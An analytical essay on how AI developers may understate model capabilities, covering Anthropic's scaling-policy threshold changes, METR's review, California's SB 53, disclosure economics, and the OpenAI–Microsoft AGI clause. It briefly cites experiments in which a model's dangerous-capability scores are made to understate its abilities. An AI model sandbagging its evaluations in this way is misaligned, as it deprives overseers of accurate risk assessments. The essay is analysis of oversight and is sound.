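Karnofsky, who spent 2025 working on Anthropic's policy, gave an inside account of pressure that outsiders can usually only infer. When he publicly explained why he wanted to change the policy, he wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, as Gallagher reports. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company while, in his view, doing the public little good. He felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards would be strong enough, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

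His account of the pressure is credible because it embarrassed his employer. But he was also arguing for a looser policy, and stressing the old policy's harmful side effects helped his case. His assurance that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight, because he helped run the process and people who reach a convenient conclusion under pressure tend to find it reasonable. What he described could also happen without anyone lying. If ten close judgements each had defensible low and high answers, a company could choose the low answer every time without making an unreasonable call.

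Anthropic's best-known decision under the old policy went the other way. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are designed to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such people significant help, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the model couldn't, which its policy required for release without the protections. Karnofsky wrote nine months later that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after running a well-funded randomised trial.

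A developer can err towards a high rating and accept a real burden, even when no outsider could have proved that it had to. But Anthropic had managed to build the safeguards that ASL-3 required. It had spent considerable effort on *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards rather than from employees stealing the model. The argument is sensible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

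The precautionary decision on ASL-3 and the pressure that Karnofsky described are compatible. Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 and still release the model, because it could apply the safeguards. At the next level, where nobody knew how to build the safeguards in time, the same caution might have stopped the company from releasing models at all.

### Moving the threshold

A developer that finds a threshold too burdensome can rewrite its framework. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

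Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. The company argued that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world more dangerous.

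It also changed the threshold for automated AI research, and kept adjusting it over the following months.

| 2026 | What Anthropic said or changed |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed the threshold, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| February 24 | Version 3.0 removes that threshold and keeps a much higher one: compressing two years of AI progress into one |
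| April 2 | Version 3.1 specifies that progress means more capable AI, not more productive researchers |
| July 8 | Version 3.4 excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes |
| November 2 | A share prospectus says that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | An amended prospectus says that the company has met it |

In the policy's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute as the year before and train three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring two normal years' gain, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If a chip shortage would have halved the rate, leaving a threefold gain, but AI tools restored it to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress. Under the July revision, the company would still not have crossed the threshold.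 Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and a steady rate may never accelerate.

The revision fits the threshold's purpose, but it also made a crossing less likely, and it took effect a week before July 15, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its next Risk Report. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) openly lists the revised threshold, along with a new one for biological and chemical weapons, so nobody who read it was misled about the change. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic had "not crossed its threshold" in both February and August might not have realized that these were two different thresholds.

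METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had doubts about the August judgement. It had access to a private version of the report and much other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI. The rate was about twice that of a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This alone would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which depends on how the rate compares with progress made without much help from AI and on whether automation plausibly caused the increase. More chips or staff could also have contributed.

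Readers cannot easily judge the disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed.

METR published both documents on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the system card for its newest model, dated November 9, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about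 a single model and the filing's is about the company's research as a whole.

According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had also admitted in the earlier filing that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened. An honest developer can therefore understate capabilities because its measurements lag behind its models, but it should disclose the lag once it knows about it.

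Karnofsky had predicted that risk reports would be easier to write honestly once the company no longer faced extreme consequences for certain conclusions. Anthropic's announcement in November is consistent with that. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits the company to measures such as ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and external review. It has to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. But the announcement alone doesn't show that this change made the difference, because the models had also improved, METR had just published its doubts, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such a risk and commercial reasons to advertise it.

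Delay was still possible under the weaker promise. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer deciding whether to declare that it has crossed a threshold may therefore still expect the declaration to lead to a costly delay, even if its policy doesn't require one.

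Williams and Freund assessed the February rewrite as outsiders in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and relied on the policy's escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On balance, they preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow. Their preference seems right where understatement is concerned, because openly weakening a policy leaves the public better informed than a biased test result does, although the public still loses the safeguard that the old policy promised.

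### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

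A developer that knew its model had crossed a threshold and publicly denied it would probably break this law, but the fine is small. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU could fine a company of that size up to $600 million. If delaying a new model by a week costs a company even $20 million in sales, the Californian fine will hardly change its decision, although the risk to its reputation might.

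The law is even weaker against a company that favors low estimates of its model's capabilities in good faith. One framework might say, "We will apply these safeguards if the model solves more than half of the test attacks," while another might say, "We will apply them if we determine that the model poses a significant risk." If the model scores 60% and the company hasn't applied the safeguards, anyone with the results can prove that it violated the first framework. To prove a violation of the second, the state would have to show that the company's determination was dishonest or unreasonable. Penalizing companies for violating their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write commitments that are hard to prove they violated.

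Some companies have separated their legal commitments from their more ambitious ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than the company's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing serious risks and included internal practices beyond current legal requirements.

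Companies can have legitimate reasons for a second document. California and the EU use their own definitions of catastrophic risk, and lawyers like to keep legal duties separate from research goals. A company that could be fined for missing any ambitious goal would set fewer of them. But the separation also makes it harder to argue that a company breaks the law when it breaks a promise in its voluntary framework. In February, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI had made a specific promise in a framework that the Midas Project considered legally binding.

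Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write them, but proposes that independent bodies should, as a private board sets American accounting rules under a regulator's supervision. This proposal matters for understatement because someone other than the developer would decide how much evidence is enough to rule a capability out.

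In a more limited step, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require leading developers to have a third party audit their safety practices, the first such requirement in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker had announced that he planned to sign it, according to *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker.

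An audit could catch a company that failed to run a promised test or ignored its result. It would help less with vague commitments, because a company can easily comply with an undemanding framework. To expose judgements that tend to understate capabilities, an auditor would need the internal results, earlier drafts of the assessment, and the freedom to publish a disagreement. METR had extensive access and that freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, but by the time it published its doubts, the models in question had been in use for more than three months.

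## Avoiding knowledge: weak tests, missing tests and restricted models

Access to a company's internal results helps an auditor only if the company ran the tests. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone build a weapon has no awkward result to explain, and its staff can honestly say they have seen no evidence of the ability. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes that claim easier to defend. The state could argue that reassuring the public without testing is unreasonable, but it would have to persuade a court.

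A test result that shows a dangerous capability can require the company to apply the safeguards in its own framework, and lawyers may find the result in the company's files years later.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists noticed this problem in ordinary product markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results.

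Suppose many companies each sell one AI model, and half of the models are risky. A company earns €20 million if buyers know its model is safe, €10 million if they know it is risky, and €15 million if nobody knows. A reliable test costs €1 million. If a company reports no test result, buyers can't tell whether it has tested.

If companies may keep bad results to themselves, they all test. When nobody else is testing, a company that tests earns €20 million if the result is good. If the result is bad, it can hide it, pass for untested and earn €15 million. That averages €17.5 million, or €16.5 million after paying for the test, which is more than the €15 million it would earn without testing. As more companies test, risky models make up a larger share of those with no published result, so buyers pay less for them and not testing becomes even less profitable. Once every company tests, buyers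 correctly infer that a company with no published result got a bad one.

Now suppose that the law obliges companies to disclose every result, and that the authorities can find out who has tested.

| Rule | Average earnings with a test, after its cost | Earnings without a test | What buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may stay silent | €14 million | €10 million | Which models are risky |
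| Companies must disclose any result | €14 million | €15 million | Nothing |

Under the second rule, buyers have no reason to suspect an untested company of hiding anything, so they pay it the average price. No company therefore tests, and buyers know less than they did before disclosure was required.

Matthews and Postlewaite made an early version of this argument in 1985, for tests that cost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies whose testing costs differ. Some companies find testing too expensive whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. When it is voluntary, companies with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested, so unravelling stops early. Companies still have some reason to test under mandatory disclosure, because they can adjust their prices to the results, but they always test more when they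 are free to stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra testing outweighs the harm from suppressed bad results.

This is a weaker case for voluntary disclosure of dangerous capabilities than it may seem. In the model, consumers benefit from hearing more good news. A regulator worried about weapons mainly needs the bad news, which companies would keep to themselves.

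Extra testing can also be wasteful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes something more valuable from information that only provides foreknowledge, and finds that sellers who are allowed to stay silent gather too much information. He therefore favours requiring sellers to disclose what they learn. In the example above, the test is worth running, for society, only if people do something useful with the result, such as keeping risky models away from children or adding safeguards.

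Shavell assumed that seller and buyer know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who already suspects there is water under her house. If she has to disclose what a surveyor finds, she may prefer not to hire one, so that buyers take her house for one whose owner had no particular reason to worry. The owners with the strongest suspicions skip the survey, although their houses would benefit most from early repair. A developer whose last model nearly reached a dangerous ability is in a similar position, because it has the most to lose from testing the next model.

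Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a right to silence gives a seller little protection if the buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the seller must answer truthfully. This complicates the earlier suggestion that regulators should ask developers which tests they have run. Asking makes a developer's silence easier to interpret, but a developer that expects the question has another reason to run fewer tests.

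### Who pays for the harm

Companies also test for their own protection. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Safeguards would cost €100 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause €500 million of harm. If the developer has to pay for all of that harm, releasing the model untested and without safeguards costs it €50 million on average. With a reliable test, it would buy safeguards only if the model needed them, at an average cost of €10 million, so it should be willing to pay up to €40 million for the test.

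If the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm, releasing the model untested costs it €5 million on average. Testing and then adding compulsory safeguards still costs it €10 million, so it would rather not test even if the test were free.

Liability law can matter as much as disclosure law. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies that must compensate customers for all harm, even if they were careful, want to learn their products' risks whether or not they have to disclose them. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

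### When a duty to test repairs the problem

If the companies in the first example had to test as well as disclose, each would spend €1 million and buyers would learn which models were risky. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not discourage testing if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies find out, but their examples show that real rules fall far short of this. American bicycle manufacturers had to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers had to expose their mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was poisonous.

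Without such a duty, tougher enforcement of disclosure can backfire. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a company that risks a fine for holding back results. In the model, stricter monitoring makes the company report less selectively but also look for less information.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, so they cannot skip testing, but they still have much influence over how hard the tests are and how much effort goes into them. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for passing. When the test is for dangerous capabilities, the developer would instead like the model to fail. If a regulator demands only "an evaluation" of hacking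 ability, the developer might test the model with a single prompt and no tools, and report a score of zero.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a test only because of weak elicitation, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do on those tasks, unless it guessed the answers or saw them during training. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

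The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, that chance is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes, so the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller. But an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one in fifty attempts.

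Time limits have a similar effect. A model that needs three hours to finish a task scores zero if testers stop it after one hour, and the score does not show how close it was to finishing.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in an ordinary run. When the model made several attempts in parallel and another program selected the best, the score rose to 82.0%, which removed about a fifth of the failures. Anthropic wanted a good score on this test and had presumably tuned the ordinary run with care. The gap between the ordinary score and the best one could be much larger on a test that a developer would be relieved to see its model fail.

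Test results also depend on who uses the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that in its chemistry trials, the model provided more capability to users who brought more expertise and elicitation. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore fairly measure what beginners would achieve but provide little evidence of what specialists could do.

Experiments described in O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* have also shown that scores on dangerous-capability tests can be made to understate what a model can do.

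None of this means that leading developers generally avoid learning what their models can do. For the same system card, Anthropic ran a trial in which five three-person teams, each with a biologist, worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. It also paid outside experts to grade work and probe the model. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It had collected evidence that made its own conclusion harder to defend, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have done.

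### Deciding that a model needs no full report

A developer can also avoid a public assessment by classifying a model as not advanced enough to need one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model". Yet OpenAI advertised it as a large improvement for programming. It solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, the company's main general-purpose model at the time.

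OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because if a stronger model is safe enough to release, a weaker one usually is too. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a stronger model that it released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. But "not frontier" only compares a model with the best available, and readers needed test results to know how GPT-4.1 could be misused. OpenAI mostly withheld information. The phrase "not frontier" can hardly have understated GPT-4.1's programming ability, because OpenAI had published the model's programming score on the day of release.

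"Frontier" has since acquired a legal meaning in California, where SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model above its compute threshold. A company can still call a smaller model unremarkable and publish nothing under that law. OpenAI's practice has changed since GPT-4.1. It published a full system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, another model aimed at programmers.

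Anthropic now publishes a system card with each major release. Its policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of any model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, but comparing each model with those already analysed, rather than with the previous update, makes it hard to escape the rule through many small updates. Ten updates that each improved a model by 5% would make it 63% better than the last one analysed.

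A developer can reuse its conclusions about one model for a later, less capable one. Anthropic relied partly on its assessment of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview when it judged whether Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could automate research. This saves effort and is sound as long as the newer model is weaker at everything relevant, but a developer that has tested the newer model only lightly may not know whether it is.

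### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 had extra safeguards. For instance, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

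A different safeguard covered requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

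Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had praised the flexibility of California's law, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

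Anthropic said it was worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's separate reason for hiding the restriction. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden one could be narrower and raise fewer false alarms, which let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

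The reversal took about a day. Anthropic announced on June 10 that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and it revised the system card on June 11. The restriction remained, and Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. According to Anthropic, a later version, Fable 5.1, relaxed one of the cybersecurity limits by allowing some searches for software vulnerabilities.

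Outside testers had trouble even with the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were measuring Fable 5 or a lesser model answering under its name. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch between models in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Through the interface most testers used, a flagged question produced a refusal, and testers had to either count it as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

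How a tester counts refusals could greatly change a model's score. The testing company Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 percentage points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

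Testers could see these refusals or find the switches in a log. The original restriction on AI development gave them no notice, so they could not have told whether a weak answer came from the safeguard or from the model's limits. Restricting one request in 3,300 would hardly change a broad average, but it could affect every question on a test of building language models. Outsiders need such tests to judge how close AI is to automating AI research, which is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

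Anthropic did not understate the model's capability to people who read the system card. It called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, published the unrestricted model's results and disclosed that it would weaken some of Fable 5's answers. But if an engineer who hadn't read page 13 asked for help with a training system and got a deliberately poor answer, she would naturally conclude that the model was bad at such work. By the definition used here, that is an understatement of the model's capability to her, because Anthropic knew the model could do better. There is no public evidence of how many users the restriction affected before Anthropic changed it.

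The safety aim doesn't change this, but it matters for judging whether the company was justified. Someone who thinks faster AI development is very dangerous may accept misleading a few engineers to slow it down. But Anthropic could pursue the same aim with a visible refusal, as it showed within the week, so the main argument for concealment was that it allowed the company to release the model sooner.

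### Would outsiders soon expose a weak result?

A sceptic might say that developers gain little from weak tests, because customers, rivals and independent testers will soon find out what the model can do. The Fable 5 episode offers some support for this view. Critics found one paragraph in a very long document within hours, and several organisations measured the safeguards' effect and published their results. If a developer reported a poor programming score for an excellent programming model, outsiders would expose the error almost immediately and embarrass the developer.

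The safeguards that protect the public from a model's dangerous abilities also keep most outsiders from testing those abilities. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic found that the public version performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, while the unrestricted version scored far higher on tests such as writing *exploits* (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Someone who tested only the public version could not have discovered that gap.

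Customers have little reason to look for abilities that a developer's testing missed, and those who do look may be the least likely to publish what they find. Rival developers have the skill to find these abilities, but some developers' terms restrict benchmarking, and a company that accuses a competitor of weak testing invites scrutiny of its own testing.

That leaves specialist evaluators who get access from the developer. They can be very useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, and METR checked its capacity for AI research. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and O'Brien argues that outside evaluators generally lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Some also need to keep their test questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5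 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

A higher score from an outsider shows that the developer's figure was too low, but not that the developer knew. The outsider may have had better tools, more time or a new idea. To show deliberate understatement, an investigator would need something like a planning document in which staff considered a stronger test and rejected it because they feared the result. If the company uses a model only internally, there may be no outside score to prompt a search for such a document.

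## Contracts that turn on artificial general intelligence

A business partner may see more of a developer's strongest models than outside testers can, and may have billions of dollars at stake in how the developer describes them. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most work better than people. Such a contract term is called an *AGI clause*.

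A declaration of AGI would have reduced Microsoft's rights, so on its face the clause gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI, or threaten to, and Microsoft a reason to deny it. People often suggest the opposite, that it gave OpenAI a reason to play down its models.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of the AGI clause from that point. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract became public during a trial in 2026, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from it.

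That definition leaves a lot to argue about. Suppose a model outperforms people at all office work, and office work earns 45% of all wages. The model falls short of "most" if physical work counts, but easily meets the definition if only work done on a computer counts.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. A declaration would have left Microsoft without commercial rights to the most valuable system it had helped fund, while OpenAI could have kept that system to itself or licensed it to someone else.

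### A definition in dollars

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. According to documents described by the news site The Information in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

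OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then earned $20 billion a year, its total profit would not reach $100 billion until the end of 2033. The test was based on what the systems were able to earn, so OpenAI might have relied on a forecast instead of waiting. It would then have had to argue about prices, costs and customers.

The profit test therefore removed most of the link between technical claims and contract rights. A model could have outperformed every scientist at research and still failed the test because it was too expensive to run. Publishing a higher benchmark score would not have ended Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI had no need to publish a lower one to preserve it. The companies had more reason to dispute profit forecasts, since OpenAI would gain from high ones if it wanted to leave the arrangement and Microsoft would gain from low ones.

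A declaration of AGI was also less of a risk to Microsoft, because it would lose its licence only once OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were owed. It is unclear how this profit test worked alongside OpenAI's power to declare AGI on its own.

### What the expert panel could and could not fix

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its business. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights that would continue after such a declaration.

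| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has an exclusive licence | Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, including to post-AGI models, but loses exclusivity |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights until 2030 at the latest | Microsoft's rights end |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI pays Microsoft | OpenAI stops paying |
| Selling access to models for use in other companies' software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | OpenAI can use other clouds |

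OpenAI still had much to gain from having AGI verified. If it owed Microsoft 20% of $40 billion in annual revenue, for example, verification would save it $8 billion a year. Microsoft would lose somewhat less, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI and would indirectly recover about $2.2 billion of that.

The panel addressed Microsoft's main worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely to escape its obligations, but it did not address understatement. Under the published terms, the panel's job began only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a false claim but had no stated role if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. Microsoft, the only other party to the contract, would have been happy for OpenAI not to declare it.

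The panel would also have needed a definition of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. If the profit test still applied, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting as much as in AI.

One term of the October agreement could have rewarded Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, for reporting a low compute figure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds" far above the compute used in training runs at the time. The companies did not publish the thresholds or explain what would happen if a model exceeded them. If the thresholds were limits, Microsoft would have had the same reason as a developer near 10^25 FLOP in Europe to prefer a counting method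 that gave a small total.

### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, Amazon and other companies announced large investments in OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). A declaration of AGI would therefore have had the same effects as before, but the payments that verified AGI could stop were likely to grow, because Microsoft's revenue share also covered what OpenAI earned through partnerships with other cloud companies, including Amazon.

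Two months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI announced on April 27 that it would pay Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). That cap is reportedly $38 billion (Outlook Business). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud.

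Through negotiation, OpenAI got much of what declaring AGI would have given it, including the freedom to use other clouds, but it gave up the chance to end the payments early. Microsoft accepted a limit on its income in return for assurance that no announcement about AGI could end that income, and it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of revenue. Under the announced terms, neither company would gain or lose anything from a declaration of AGI. OpenAI's April post did not mention the rights to its research methods, but its president, Greg Brockman, later said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

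In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) quotes an analyst who saw the change partly as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. That would help explain why Microsoft was willing to give up exclusivity, but it isn't evidence of how close either company thought AGI was.

### Reasons for OpenAI to be cautious

OpenAI had a contractual interest in declaring AGI, but it also had to consider its dependence on Microsoft. In October 2020 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, that it could not compete with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". He thought Microsoft was the best way to get the money with the least compromise, according to an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Five years later, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to its restructuring, and half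 of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring going ahead.

Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, or about $280 billion. Microsoft could not easily give up a customer of that size. But before the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had fewer alternatives, because Microsoft had a right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

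A declaration of AGI could also have ended up in court. Suppose it had a one-in-five chance of being upheld and would save OpenAI $40 billion if it were, but would cost $15 billion in legal fees and lost computing either way. OpenAI would then lose $7 billion on average by declaring AGI. A company in this position would preserve the threat without carrying it out, because Microsoft would not know exactly how OpenAI judged those odds and might make concessions to remove the risk.

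None of this amounts to understatement. If OpenAI had privately believed that it had AGI and said nothing, it would have been withholding information. Telling Microsoft or the public that AGI was far away would have been understatement, and it would also have weakened the threat, since Microsoft could have cited the statement to a court or the panel.

The better argument that the clause encouraged understatement is that a partner whose licence ends at AGI will pay less for it if AGI seems close. For example, if a licence is worth $3 billion a year to the partner, it is worth $30 billion if AGI is ten years away but only $9 billion if AGI is three years away, ignoring interest. OpenAI therefore had a reason to make AGI seem distant when it was asking Microsoft for new investment, and close when it was renegotiating the terms. The companies addressed this in 2025 by extending the licence to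 post-AGI models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave Microsoft a falsely low account of its models, and Microsoft was in a good position to notice one because it had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use.

### Musk's argument that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI another reason to deny that it had AGI when he sued it in a California state court in February 2024. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He could cite a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. The paper's publication suggests that Microsoft's contract did not control what its staff said about AGI.

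Musk's argument was weak under the contract's definition of artificial general intelligence. GPT-4 could answer difficult exam questions and write short programs, but it could not reliably do a day's office work by itself, let alone outperform people at most economically valuable work. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a federal one that August.

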